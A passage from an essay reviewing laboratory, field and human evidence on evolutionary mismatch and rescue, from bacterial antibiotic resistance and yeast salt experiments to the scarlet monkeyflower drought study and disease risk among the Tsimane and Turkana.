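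A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose mutation A lets a cell survive a low dose, and mutation B extends this to the full dose but does nothing without A. Each arises once in 100 million cell divisions, and the population has a billion cells. If the full dose comes at once, a cell needs both mutations to survive, and both arise in the same division only once in 10¹⁶ divisions. If a low dose comes first, cells with A take over. Once there are a billion of them, about ten acquire B each generation before the full dose arrives.

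Lindsey's team checked this explanation by reconstructing combinations of the mutations. They found that the effect of one mutation depended strongly on which others the cell already had, so the most resistant bacteria could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones. The moving-optimum model does not include this dependence between mutations, and slow change is safer in it because the population lags less far behind. In the antibiotic experiment, slow change also let bacteria evolve resistance by a route that was practically unavailable under sudden change.

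Slow change also lets individual cells adjust without mutation, and this plasticity can be mistaken for evolution. Bell describes algae that had evolved in salty water and could survive a direct transfer into 20 grams of salt per litre, which killed their ancestors. But the ancestors also survived it if they had first spent time at a lower concentration, and with the same preparation the evolved algae tolerated about 40 grams. *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa* likewise reports that the highest salinity the species could withstand depended on how fast the salt increased. Survival rates alone therefore can't show how much slow change helps through selection and how much through plasticity. The antibiotic experiment is stronger evidence for selection because Lindsey's team identified the mutations.

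Gonzalez and Bell (2011), in *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment*, varied both the speed of environmental change and how far yeast could migrate. Each plate had 60 small wells of genetically identical yeast, with salt increasing from one side to the other to represent the variation in conditions across a species' range. Over time, the salt stayed constant on some plates and rose slowly or quickly on others. A robot moved no yeast between wells, moved it only between neighbouring wells, or moved it across the whole plate. There were four plates for each of the nine combinations, or 2,160 populations in total.

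Yeast was most likely to evolve tolerance when the salt rose slowly and some cells could migrate. Bell reports that populations at the edge of their range recovered about twice as often with migration as without it, although only 5% of cells moved in each growth cycle. Gonzalez and Bell were surprised at how often these small, highly stressed populations adapted. Population size isn't the only factor, because a small population at the edge is already under selection for the ability it will need later, and migrants can bring in useful mutations.

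### When earlier stress helps

In the second stage of the 2011 experiment, all the yeast suddenly received a severe dose of salt. Populations that had already experienced rising salt recovered more often. The effect of past migration is less clear. Gonzalez and Bell reported that populations on connected plates were also more likely to recover, but Bell later wrote in a review that migration made little difference at this stage.

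In *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change* (2013), Gonzalez and Bell tested the effect of earlier stress on survival in two related species, baker's yeast and the wild yeast *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. They kept hundreds of populations at various survivable salt levels for about a hundred generations, then moved them all to 150 grams per litre, around four times as salty as the sea. They expected earlier stress to help, because a mutation that helps a cell in fairly salty water should also help it in very salty water. Baker's yeast populations did survive more often if they came from saltier conditions, but wild yeast populations from saltier conditions survived less often.

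Bell's tentative explanation is that baker's yeast tolerated salt much better to begin with, so the same conditions may have exerted useful selection on it but only weakened the other species. Among the surviving populations of both species, the fittest were large populations from low salt (below 20 grams per litre) and small ones from high salt (above 80), while those from intermediate levels did worse. Gonzalez and Bell had predicted this pattern. Large populations produce many mutations, and harsh conditions make a larger share of mutations useful, but populations under moderate stress have neither advantage.

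A history of stress does not reliably make a population robust, even to more of the same stress, and it can do harm when the later stress is of a different kind. Lachapelle and colleagues (2017) exposed algae that had recovered in one hostile environment to another. These populations died out more often than ones that had lived in benign conditions, and differences in population size did not explain it. In a yeast experiment by Samani and Bell (2016), the effect of earlier stress changed over time. Populations that had survived on food they could barely digest were more likely than unstressed ones to die out immediately after a new shock, but the survivors were more likely to recover in later generations. Bell concludes that the earlier rescue had weakened the yeast's plastic response and strengthened its evolutionary one.

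Surviving past crises may not be evidence of general resilience. In this experiment, an earlier crisis made populations less able to get through the first shock of new conditions with the abilities they already had.

### Twelve lines on glucose

While rescue experiments test whether populations survive, other experiments test whether an ability that selection has improved in one environment is useful in another. The best-known example is the long-term experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Researchers transfer each population daily into fresh liquid containing glucose as food. The bacteria's fitness in these conditions rose at first in large steps and then more slowly, and *Seven Years at High Salinity* mentions modelling that suggests ever smaller gains with no upper limit on fitness.

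The bacteria also changed in ways that had little obvious connection with glucose. The University of Texas at Austin's *Bacteria show capacity for rapid beneficial mutations* (2016) reports that researchers found more than 14,000 genetic changes across the 12 populations, and that six populations had come to mutate at much higher rates than the others. Researchers could use those six to investigate why abilities decay.

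An unused ability can decay for two reasons. In a trade-off, the same mutation that improves growth on glucose damages growth on another food. In mutation accumulation, harmful mutations build up in genes that the bacteria no longer need, because selection no longer removes them. Losses from trade-offs should come early, while useful mutations are spreading fastest, whereas losses from mutation accumulation should be greatest in the populations with the highest mutation rates.

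In 2000 Cooper and Lenski reported that, after 20,000 generations, the lines had lost some of their ability to use many other foods. They attributed the losses to trade-offs because most had come early and the lines with high mutation rates had not lost significantly more than the rest. Leiby and Marx (2014) retested the lines at 50,000 generations, measuring growth directly instead of relying on a respiration test as the earlier study had. They found far fewer declines, and the evolved bacteria often grew better than their ancestor on foods other than glucose. The declines were concentrated in the lines with high mutation rates.

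The later result deserves more weight, because selection acts more directly on growth than on respiration. It is mildly reassuring, because 50,000 generations of selection for one task left most other abilities intact and improved some. But the ancestor could already use most of the foods, so this was mainly a test of whether old abilities last. New abilities can take a long time to evolve. The liquid in Lenski's flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present, and only one of the 12 lines has evolved the ability to do so, after about 31,000 generations.

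High mutation rates can also make bacteria worse at coping with new conditions. In another experiment, populations with different mutation rates evolved for 3,000 generations and were then grown in more than 90 unfamiliar chemical environments. Populations with modestly raised rates outperformed their ancestors in some of these environments, but some populations with the highest rates did not thrive in any.

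### Selection in fluctuating conditions

If selection for a single environment produces generalists only by accident, selection in many environments might produce them more reliably. AI developers hope for something similar when they train models on very broad data. In laboratory experiments, the results depend a good deal on how the environment varies.

Dhar and colleagues, in *Yeast Adapts to a Changing Stressful Environment by Evolving*, exposed three yeast populations to salt for ten generations at a time, alternating with chemicals that cause oxidative damage, for 300 generations. Exposure to the chemicals came to protect the cells against salt, but not the reverse. Gene activity also suggested that the yeast had begun to prepare for the next stress before it arrived. This preparation helps while the cycle continues, but it depends on a cue, so if the order of the stresses changed, the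 yeast would presumably prepare for the wrong one.

Karve and colleagues (2015) randomly changed the acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide in their *E. coli* cultures every day. After about 170 generations, the bacteria were no fitter than control populations in any of the three conditions used for selection, but they were fitter in four conditions they had never met. They had apparently become better at pumping toxins out of their cells, a defence that works against many substances. This is the most encouraging of these results, although the defence helps only against threats that a cell can pump out.

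Temporary relief from stress can harm a population. Bell reports that when researchers gradually raised the temperature for populations of viruses that infect bacteria, occasional returns to the original temperature made rescue less frequent.

### From microbes to people

In all these experiments the researchers chose the conditions and ran several copies of each treatment, so a consistent difference between treatments is good evidence of cause. Such evidence is hard to get from wild populations. But the experiments used organisms with an enormous supply of mutations. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, point out that in an untreated patient, HIV produces every possible single-letter mutation many times a day. For plants and animals they give an average rate of about one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation. At that rate, in a population of 1,000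 animals, each with two copies of its genome, a mutation at any particular letter would arise about once every 50,000 generations.

Animals and plants in small populations therefore have to rely on standing variation, because they can seldom accumulate new mutations one after another as *E. coli* did. Sexual reproduction partly makes up for this by combining existing variants. Bell cites an experiment in which ryegrass received doses of the herbicide glyphosate too low to kill every plant. After three or four rounds of selection and crossing, a third of the offspring survived the dose farmers normally use. Exposure to low doses can thus help a plant population survive a higher one without any new mutations.

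Unlike people, microbes also can't learn from a neighbour's mistake or pass on a technique. Learning and culture could make human adjustment much faster than these experiments suggest, though they could also spread bad habits quickly. Most of the experiments worsened only one condition, such as the level of salt or an antibiotic, along a scale the researchers knew in advance. People facing a broad technological change would have to deal with several changes at once. An adjustment that helps with one might make another worse, much as the algae that had recovered from one stress were more likely to die of the next.

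## Field observations of animals and plants in altered habitats

Field studies are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but only they can show whether mismatch and rescue occur in animals and plants that have ordinary mutation rates and live with competitors, predators and bad weather. In the evidence so far, some animals prefer options that harm them, while other species have recovered from a disaster or flourished in places where their ancestors never lived.

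### When an animal prefers the worse option

Many other animals make mistakes like the jewel beetles'. A Cuban tree frog, for example, tries to eat a Christmas light in a photograph that National Geographic (2013) used to introduce a review of evolutionary traps by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih. Such errors may kill an animal, make it miss a chance to breed or merely waste its time. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) use the term "ecological trap" for an evolutionary trap in which an animal chooses a poor place to live.

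The photograph shows an error but not necessarily a trap, since the frog may have had no better option. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) set three conditions for demonstrating an ecological trap. Individuals must prefer one habitat to another or like both equally. A reasonable measure of fitness, such as the number of young raised, must differ between the habitats. And fitness must be lower in the habitat the animals prefer, or like equally, than in another available habitat.

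Preference is hard to establish. A high density of animals in a poor habitat doesn't prove that they prefer it, because stronger rivals may have forced them out of a better one. Robertson and Hutto recommend other evidence, such as which sites migrating birds occupy first, where dominant individuals live, and what animals choose in experiments. They applied their three conditions to the literature from 1969 to 2005 and found only a few solid cases. They concluded that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

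They also distinguish two degrees of trap. A bird that eats insects might pick its nest site by the fresh green of the leaves. If foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide, that part looks as green as the rest but holds less food, and the bird is equally likely to settle in either. This is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird may prefer the sprayed part, which makes the trap severe.

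Insects that breed in water are perhaps the clearest example, according to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth*. Some roads and buildings reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die. Street lighting can make this worse. In *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017) explain that insects evolved to navigate by the moon, which artificial lights resemble, and that asphalt looks like a pond to them because it polarizes the light it reflects.

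A calculation with invented numbers shows why the strength of the preference matters. Suppose each female leaves two daughters if she lays in water and none if she lays on a road, and that roads make up a fifth of the shiny surface area available. If she likes both equally, a fifth of the eggs die and the population still grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation. If roads are five times as attractive as water per unit area, 56% of the eggs are laid on roads. The growth factor is then 0.89, and the population halves in about six generations.

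The trap also selects against the preference that causes it. Suppose 1% of the females have no preference for roads and their daughters inherit this. These females leave 1.8 times as many daughters as the others, so the population falls by about a third over five generations and then grows again. If every female has the preference, the population dies out. Schlaepfer and colleagues make the general point that a trap can cause extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts.

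Robertson and Hutto add that a trap can last a long time if it covers only a small part of the available habitat, because selection against the preference for it is then weak. Old traps are therefore likely to be fairly mild for the population as a whole, even if they are deadly to the individuals they catch.

Learning could free an animal from a trap sooner, but only if the animal gets a second try. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one opportunity in its life. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, make the journey from nest to sea only once. They normally find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon, but lights on beachfront buildings can lead them inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

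Detecting an ecological trap takes much more data when a habitat lowers breeding success without reducing it to zero, as many do. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, followed tree swallows for ten years in a network of 400 nest boxes in southern Québec. They first looked for the features of the boxes and their surroundings that the birds preferred, then compared those features with breeding success. They call the swallows' choices nonideal, but in their full title they raise evidence for an ecological trap only as a question.

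### The scarlet monkeyflower

The best field evidence that selection can act in time comes from the scarlet monkeyflower, *Mimulus cardinalis*, a perennial that grows along streams from Baja California to southern Oregon. Amy Angert and Seema Sheth began monitoring it in 2010, two years before California entered its most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. *Science* published the results in March 2026 as *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*. The detailed figures below come from an October 2024 preprint by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, less cautiously titled *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, and the published figures may differ.

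To demonstrate evolutionary rescue, the team had to show that the drought caused the populations to decline, that the populations evolved during the decline, and that this evolution caused their recovery.

To measure the decline, the team visited 19 populations every year from 2010 to 2018, recorded survival, growth, reproduction and new plants, and combined these records into a growth factor for each population. Over the drought, 15 of the 19 populations were declining. Populations whose winters were driest compared with their own past average had the lowest growth factors. Some shrank by as much as 90% from their peak, according to Prisco's *A wildflower in California reveals a newly documented evolutionary process*.

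To study evolution, the team first had to identify gene variants that might help in a drought. They sequenced 347 plants collected from 55 populations between 2007 and 2011 and looked for variants that were more common in particular climates. Of about 2.2 million sites in the genome where plants differed, 605 were associated with climate. They assumed that a variant common in hot, dry places before the drought would spread elsewhere when conditions turned hot and dry.

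The researchers then sequenced 401 plants sampled from 11 populations between 2010 and 2016, and followed 374 of these genomic sites through the drought. For each site, they fitted a curve to the frequency of the drought-associated variant over time. The slope, S, is positive if the variant became more common. On the usual logistic scale, S = 0.2 means that a variant would rise from 50% to about 77% of the gene copies in a population over six years.

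Frequencies also drift by chance, especially in small and shrinking populations. To allow for this, the team repeatedly drew random sets of sites that had no association with climate and calculated their slopes too. In three of the 11 populations, the median S at the climate sites was higher than drift would explain. In two more, it was positive but within the range of chance. In four of the seven central and northern populations, the median was negative, indicating a shift towards variants from cooler and wetter places.

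The team suggests that this reversal occurred because plants can survive drought in more than one way. A plant may grow fast and set seed before the water runs out, or grow slowly and conserve water, and the variants that help with one strategy may hinder the other. This is plausible, and greenhouse comparisons of plants from before and during the drought also found that northern and southern populations had changed in different directions. But the explanation is hard to refute because it can account for changes in either direction.

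After the drought, 14 of the 19 populations had average growth factors above 1, and three remained extinct within the area the team monitored. The main finding is that populations with a higher median S during the drought grew faster afterwards (R² = 0.46, P = 0.019), though only ten populations had enough data of both kinds for this regression. If it was an ordinary straight-line fit, the P value implies a correlation of about 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.17 to 0.93. The association is probably real, but it could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

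Some evidence suggests that genetic variation present before the drought helped populations recover. Diversity at the climate sites predicted recovery only weakly across all the populations with suitable data (R² = 0.12, P = 0.093). R² rose to 0.82 when the team removed three outliers with exceptionally many new plants. However, the number of new plants is used to calculate the growth factor, so the team excluded populations partly because of the outcome it wanted to predict. Diversity across the whole genome did not predict recovery.

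Anstett and colleagues considered two rival explanations for the recovery and found little support for either. If the populations had recovered simply because the drought ended, those with the wettest and coolest weather afterwards should have grown fastest, and they did not. Alternatively, the populations that had lost the most plants might have grown fastest because the survivors had more room, but growth before the end of the drought had almost no correlation with growth after it (r = 0.01).

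The first of these tests compares populations with one another, so it can show that differences in later weather don't explain differences in recovery, but not that the plants would have recovered if the drought had continued everywhere. In Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model of rescue, conditions stay bad, but here the rain came back. Some populations also seem to have recovered without much help from evolution. At most five of the 19 populations failed to grow on average, so at least five of the ten in the main regression did grow, yet no more than three of those ten had evolved towards drought-associated variants by more than chance would explain.

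Other studies of the same species found less evolution. Vtipil and Sheth (2020), in *A resurrection study reveals limited evolution of phenology*, grew plants from seeds collected before and after the drought in the same environment. They expected the later generation to flower earlier, but it did not. This fits fairly well with the genetic results. Anstett told Prisco that the plants had shifted towards slow growth, which would not make them flower early.

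A larger field test found few evolutionary changes, all of them small, which is harder to reconcile with rapid evolution. *Evolutionary responses to historic drought across the range of scarlet monkeyflower* (2025) compared plants descended from 2010 and 2017 seed from six populations, grown in three outdoor gardens in the north, centre and south of the range. The researchers measured leaf and water-use traits, survival and reproduction. They suggest that variable field conditions may hide genetic differences that show up in a greenhouse. If so, changes in gene frequencies may overstate how differently the plants now perform outdoors.

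It is also unclear whether the adaptation will help in the long term, according to Anstett in *Rapid evolution can ‘rescue’ species from climate change* (2026), a Cornell press release. The team has not identified the genes responsible. The preprint suggests that plants that survived one drought may be better prepared for the next, as in some microbial experiments. Alternatively, selection may have used up variation that the populations will need later, and southern plants may be near their physiological limits.

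The monkeyflower is a favourable case for evolutionary rescue because it is abundant, genetically diverse and relatively short-lived. In UBC Science's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026), Angert asks which species will be like the monkeyflower and which like Douglas fir or red cedar. Roby (2026), in *Some of California's wildflowers are evolving rapidly to survive*, quotes a commentary in which Mark Urban and Laurinne Balstad also say the next challenge is to identify when rescue is possible.

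### Killifish and Tasmanian devils

Before the monkeyflower study, the best-known candidates for rescue among wild animals were killifish in polluted water and Tasmanian devils exposed to a contagious facial cancer spread by biting. In both cases researchers found genetic changes that appear to confer resistance. The killifish study that Anstett and colleagues cite attributes the rescue to adaptive introgression, in which the fish acquired useful variants by interbreeding with another species. Models of a single isolated population leave out this source of variation.

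Anstett and colleagues consider both cases weaker than their own because the link between genetic change and population size is indirect. A variant that protects against a cancer may spread while the population keeps shrinking, or a population may stabilize because the disease has fewer animals to infect. To test whether evolution aided recovery, researchers need to track population size and genetic change in the same populations and check whether those that evolved more also recovered more. The monkeyflower team did this, but with only ten populations.

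Anstett and colleagues also point out that the fish and the devils each faced very strong selection from a single new threat, whereas climate change alters several conditions at once and in cycles. The two cases are therefore limited evidence about more complicated changes. However, a contagious cancer or a polluted estuary can persist for many generations, while the monkeyflower's drought ended after four years. A population that recovers while the threat persists comes closer to what the theory means by rescue.

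### Species that thrive where they never evolved

Invasive species are the strongest field evidence against the idea that species generally fail in new conditions. Zebra mussels come from the waters around the Black and Caspian Seas. Ships brought them to the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s, and they have since spread through much of the continent, covering hard surfaces and clogging water pipes. Although they had not evolved in Lake Erie, they did at least as well there as in their native waters.

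One explanation for the mussels' success is that the Great Lakes differed from their native waters in ways that hardly mattered to them. A mussel needs fresh water, plankton, calcium for its shell and something hard to attach to, and the lakes had all of these. Some differences may even have helped, if the mussels left parasites behind or met native competitors that were unused to them. Another explanation is that the mussels can cope with a wide range of conditions. Their success in one new place isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would compare how a species fares in many new places, some like its native range and some very different.

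When an invading species' evolved abilities still work in a new habitat, its arrival often causes mismatch in native species. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) describes how an invader can change an environment so that the natives' normal decision rules no longer work. The natives may adjust by evolving or by learning.

Successful invaders can also fall into evolutionary traps. Robertson (2017) reviews traps that people set to control pests and invasive species, and finds them effective and highly specific to their targets. A species may cope well across a continent and still respond fatally to one artificial cue, particularly if someone who understands its behaviour designed that cue. Success in a new environment is weak evidence that a species can resist deliberate manipulation.

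### Cases that nobody recorded

Field observations can show that something happens, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often. People notice a lake full of mussels, but they seldom notice a few larvae that arrived in ballast water and died. Suppose 100 species reach a new region and five establish themselves. If biologists record all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, the recorded success rate will be 50%, when the true rate is 5%. Famous invaders are therefore poor evidence that competence usually carries over to new conditions, because most of the failures are missing from the sample.

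The literature on traps has the opposite bias, because researchers have much more reason to publish on animals that die on roads or crawl towards hotel lights than on animals that ignore both. Robertson and Hutto began their review by searching for the terms "ecological trap", "evolutionary trap" and "maladaptive", so they mostly found studies by researchers who already suspected a problem. These studies can't show what share of species cope with roads and lights. The worst traps may also be missing, because researchers can't study the behaviour of a population that vanished before anyone surveyed it.

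Evidence for rescue has a similar problem, since a surviving population attracts researchers who want to know how it survived. The monkeyflower team largely avoided this bias by choosing its populations before the drought and continuing to visit them all, so its results include the three local extinctions. But this protects against bias only within one species, and similar studies of other species will probably attract less attention if they find no rescue. Jeff Diez, a biologist who did not take part, told Prisco that it took an extraordinary effort to show rescue in a single species, and that species are bound to differ enormously in how fast they can evolve.

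Records of deliberate introductions give a better estimate of how often species cope with a new place than a list of successful invaders does, because they can include the releases that failed. When people release an insect to control a weed, or a bird for hunting, they often write down how many they released and where. These releases are still not a random sample, because people usually choose species that they expect to survive.

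## Comparisons of human populations in old and new conditions

Many people have moved from herding or foraging to city life within a generation or two, and researchers can compare them with relatives who stayed behind. Researchers have been interested mainly in the medical effects. Heart disease, type 2 diabetes and other non-infectious diseases are now the leading cause of death worldwide, and people have blamed them on modern life for at least a century.

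Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three tests for the claim that a disease results from evolutionary mismatch. The disease must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the old one. An identified difference between the two environments must account for this. That difference must also cause the disease through a mechanism, ideally one involving a gene variant that past selection favoured because it improved health in the old environment, but that damages health in the new one.

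The old environment no longer exists, so Lea and colleagues propose using groups that still live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. These groups eat little processed food, are physically active and rarely see a doctor. They aren't ancestral populations. Human ways of life have always changed, so no group has ever matched its surroundings perfectly.

### Heart disease

The Tsimane, some 16,000 people who hunt, fish and farm along a tributary of the Amazon in Bolivia, have the lowest levels of coronary artery disease on record. *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane* (Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) reports scans of their coronary arteries for calcium, a sign of the deposits that lead to heart attacks. Of 705 people aged 40 or over, 85% had no calcium and 3% scored above 100, the study's threshold for significant disease. Among the 48 people over 75,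 four (8%) scored 100 or more, about a fifth of the rate in industrial populations. This group was small, so the true figure could be as high as 20%, about half the industrial rate. The comparison may understate the difference, because most of the industrial studies excluded people who already had heart disease.

About half of the Tsimane who were scanned had high levels of a blood marker of inflammation, and Gurven, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Inflammation and Infection Do Not Promote Arterial Aging*, describe a population with short life expectancy and many infections. Kaplan's team compared people of similar ages, so early deaths don't simply explain the clean arteries. But early deaths could explain part of the difference if people prone to heart disease were also more likely to die young of something else.

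Heart disease existed before industrial life. Eurac Research reports that an international team scanned 237 adult mummies from around the world and found atherosclerosis, the build-up of deposits in the arteries, in more than 37%. Many of these people came from farming societies, and the scans covered arteries outside the heart, so the figure is hard to compare with the Tsimane's.

Living in the countryside doesn't reliably protect people's arteries either. In *Burden of subclinical coronary atherosclerosis among asymptomatic adults*, a study of rural South India, 25.6% of 2,961 people aged 35 to 65 had coronary calcium, compared with 15% of the generally older Tsimane. By contrast, *Low Prevalence of Coronary Artery Calcium in High Cardiometabolic Risk Kenyan Adults* reports that only 18% of the Kenyans had calcium despite their high risk, compared with 34% and 67% in two lower-risk American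 groups. Modern habits may take decades to damage arteries, or the populations may differ in some other way.

Physical activity is the environmental difference with the best support. According to Lea and colleagues, people in subsistence groups get five to ten times as much of it as adults in industrial societies. They cite data on 661,137 American and European adults, among whom those as active as the Tsimane (over two hours of moderate or vigorous activity a day) had similarly low rates of heart disease. However, people who can exercise for two hours a day are probably healthier and richer to begin with. The Tsimane also have low cholesterol and rarely smoke, and Kaplan and colleagues say it is still unknown how much each factor contributes.

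The evidence therefore shows that heart disease is more common in the new environment, and largely supports an environmental cause. Exercise makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, which is a plausible bodily mechanism. The genetic evidence is much thinner. Byars and colleagues, cited in *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* (Brassington, Arner and colleagues, 2024), found signs of past selection more often than chance would explain at gene variants linked to coronary disease. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the variants used to improve anyone's health.

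A better hint comes from *APOE4*, a variant that raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease in industrial populations. Among the Tsimane, it seems to reduce inflammation without increasing the risk of heart disease. Risk factors other than genes can also have opposite associations with disease in different environments. Low testosterone is associated with more deaths from heart disease among men in industrial countries, but *Testosterone is positively associated with coronary artery calcium* reports that Tsimane with more testosterone had more calcium in their coronary arteries. Obesity may explain the pattern in industrial countries, because it affects both testosterone and the heart.

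Failing to find a suitable gene is only weak evidence against mismatch. If humans need exercise because of genes they all share, there are no people without those genes for comparison. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that their genetic test can't detect such cases.

### APOL1, CREBRF and thrifty genes

Lea and colleagues found only a few clear genetic cases of mismatch. Their best example is *APOL1*, a gene with some variants that protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. These variants are common in parts of Africa where the parasites live, but they raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans.

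The APOL1 variant may damage the kidneys regardless of environment. *APOL1 Bi- and Monoallelic Variants and Chronic Kidney Disease in West Africans* (Gbadegesin et al., 2024) found higher odds of kidney disease among carriers in Ghana and Nigeria too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sleeping sickness would kill 5% of people without the variant and none of those with it, while kidney disease kills an extra 2% of carriers everywhere. Carriers would be 3 percentage points better off where the parasite lives and 2 points worse off where it doesn't. In this example, the variant becomes harmful on balance in America because its benefit disappears while the harm to the kidneys stays the same.

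The second example is a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that is common in Samoa and shows signs of past selection. It raises the odds of obesity about 1.3-fold, and in laboratory cells it reduces energy use and increases fat storage. These findings fit the idea that the variant once helped people survive food shortages. But carriers are also less likely to have type 2 diabetes, by a factor of about 1.6, and a later study of Polynesians linked the variant to early insulin release. Whether modern food makes the variant harmful therefore depends on the disease. Its past benefit is also only inferred from the signs of selection and the cell experiments, because nobody has measured the health of carriers living as their ancestors did.

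*CREBRF* attracted attention because it resembles a gene that the geneticist James Neel hypothesized in 1962. According to his thrifty-gene hypothesis, famines favoured people whose bodies stored fat efficiently when food was plentiful, and the same genes give their descendants diabetes now that food is always plentiful. This would be misdirected competence, as defined earlier, since the body is still good at storing energy for famines that no longer occur.

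Brassington and colleagues describe several objections to Neel's hypothesis. He assumed a simple genetic cause and didn't distinguish the two main types of diabetes, which he later corrected. A deeper problem is that he assumed frequent famine, and comparisons across many societies have not found that hunter-gatherers were especially prone to it. They move, eat many different foods and share what they have, so a thrifty body would give a person less of an advantage. Some researchers suggest that selection for thrift began only with farming, but the evidence linking famine deaths to body fat is not straightforward.

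John Speakman has proposed a rival explanation, that genes for obesity spread by chance once early humans no longer had to outrun predators. If so, obesity isn't a case of selected competence failing, because selection never favoured it. Brassington and colleagues consider this idea poorly supported. They take another explanation more seriously, the thrifty-phenotype hypothesis of Hales and Barker. Under this hypothesis, a poorly nourished fetus develops in a way that helps it survive early on but raises its risk of diabetes later. One review found that low birth weight was associated with later metabolic disease in about 30 populations. Diabetes would then result from developmental plasticity responding to a cue that has become misleading, and the populations with the most diabetes wouldn't need to have special genes.

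A weaker version of Neel's idea, that the whole human species may be somewhat thrifty, is easier to defend. Humans store more fat than other primates, and their large brains, long lives and frequent births all need a lot of energy. But this version does not predict any particular gene variant, and the search for variants has had little success. A 2009 study of the 30 variants then known to affect diabetes or obesity did not find the excess of past selection that Neel's hypothesis predicts.

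### The Turkana

The most detailed attempt to find a mismatch gene concerns the Turkana, herders in northwest Kenya. In some areas and seasons, 70 to 80% of their diet comes from animals, mostly as milk. Water is so scarce that 89% of the 175 people tested were at least slightly dehydrated. In *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya*, Lea, Caldas and colleagues (2025) sequenced 367 genomes, 308 from Turkana and 59 from neighbouring peoples. They found eight stretches of DNA that three statistical methods all identified as likely targets of selection.

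One of the eight stretches of DNA lies near *STC1*, a gene active in the part of the kidney that makes the final adjustment to how much water the body keeps. Mice given limited water had more STC1 protein in their kidneys, and human kidney cells made more of the gene's product after exposure to the hormone that makes the body conserve water. The same stretch also showed signs of selection in the Daasanach, herders on the other side of Lake Turkana who speak an unrelated language.

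Evidence from the Turkana themselves is weaker. Two of the six variants tested near the gene were associated with urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, but both associations fell just short of the usual 5% threshold after correction for multiple tests. It is also unknown which variant selection favoured. The three with the strongest signs of selection occur in 75 to 84% of gene copies in the Turkana but, on average, in about 97% outside Africa, where most people's ancestors didn't herd animals in a desert. The researchers suggest that the variants became common outside Africa by chance when small groups left the continent.

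The study estimates that selection near *STC1* began about 350 generations ago, acting on variation that already existed, with an advantage of about 4% per generation. The team calls these figures rough, but they are similar to estimates for malaria resistance and for the ability to digest milk as an adult, so this is strong selection by human standards. Even if each copy of a variant raised fitness by the full 4%, the variant would take ten generations to rise from 50% to 60% of the copies in a population. The Turkana arrived in their present, drier homeland only 200 to 250 years (about ten generations) ago, so most of this adaptation must have happened before they came.

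Some Turkana have since moved to cities. More than 90% of the herders regularly consume blood, milk and red meat, but in the cities nobody regularly consumes blood, 47% drink milk and 31% eat red meat. City dwellers have more markers of heart-disease risk, different levels of urea and creatinine (another waste product) and different activity in genes involved in inflammation and the response to heat. Genes whose activity differed between city and countryside were also more likely to lie near signs of past selection. Because the comparison is within one people, it is better evidence for an environmental cause than a comparison of Tsimane with Americans, although people who choose to move may still differ from those who stay.

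Whether the selected variants harm people in cities remains unknown. The genetic test requires urban carriers to be less healthy than urban non-carriers, and the article doesn't report that they are. The comparison would also be difficult, because if a variant makes up 84% of gene copies, only about 2.6% of people have no copy of it, or 11 people in a sample of 447. And if one of the three leading variants did much harm in cities by itself, it would be harming billions of city dwellers outside Africa. The variant that matters may be a different one, found mainly in East Africa. Fernandez (2025), in *Genetic adaptations helped East African nomadic pastoralists adapt to constant water stress*, quotes Michael Gurven, one of the researchers, as saying that life in towns raises the Turkana's risk of high blood pressure, kidney disease and diabetes. That may well be true, but moving to a town might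 raise anyone's risk, whatever their genes.

### Snakes, spiders and guns

Mismatch is harder to test in mental traits than in kidneys. Hoogland and Ploeger (2022), in *Two Different Mismatches*, cite a comparison of women in four places that found the least depression in rural Nigeria and the most in the urban United States, but they warn that people in different cultures may express depression differently. They also cite as evidence trials in which exercise, better sleep or a change of diet relieved depression. These trials show that the treatments work, but they don't show that a lack of exercise, poor sleep or the earlier diet caused the depression, just as aspirin's effect on headaches doesn't show that a lack of aspirin causes them.

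Experiments on fear test competence more directly, because they compare people's responses to old and new dangers. In the 1970s the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared humans to learn some fears more easily than others. If he was right, people should learn to fear snakes more easily than guns or electrical sockets, even where the modern dangers kill far more people.

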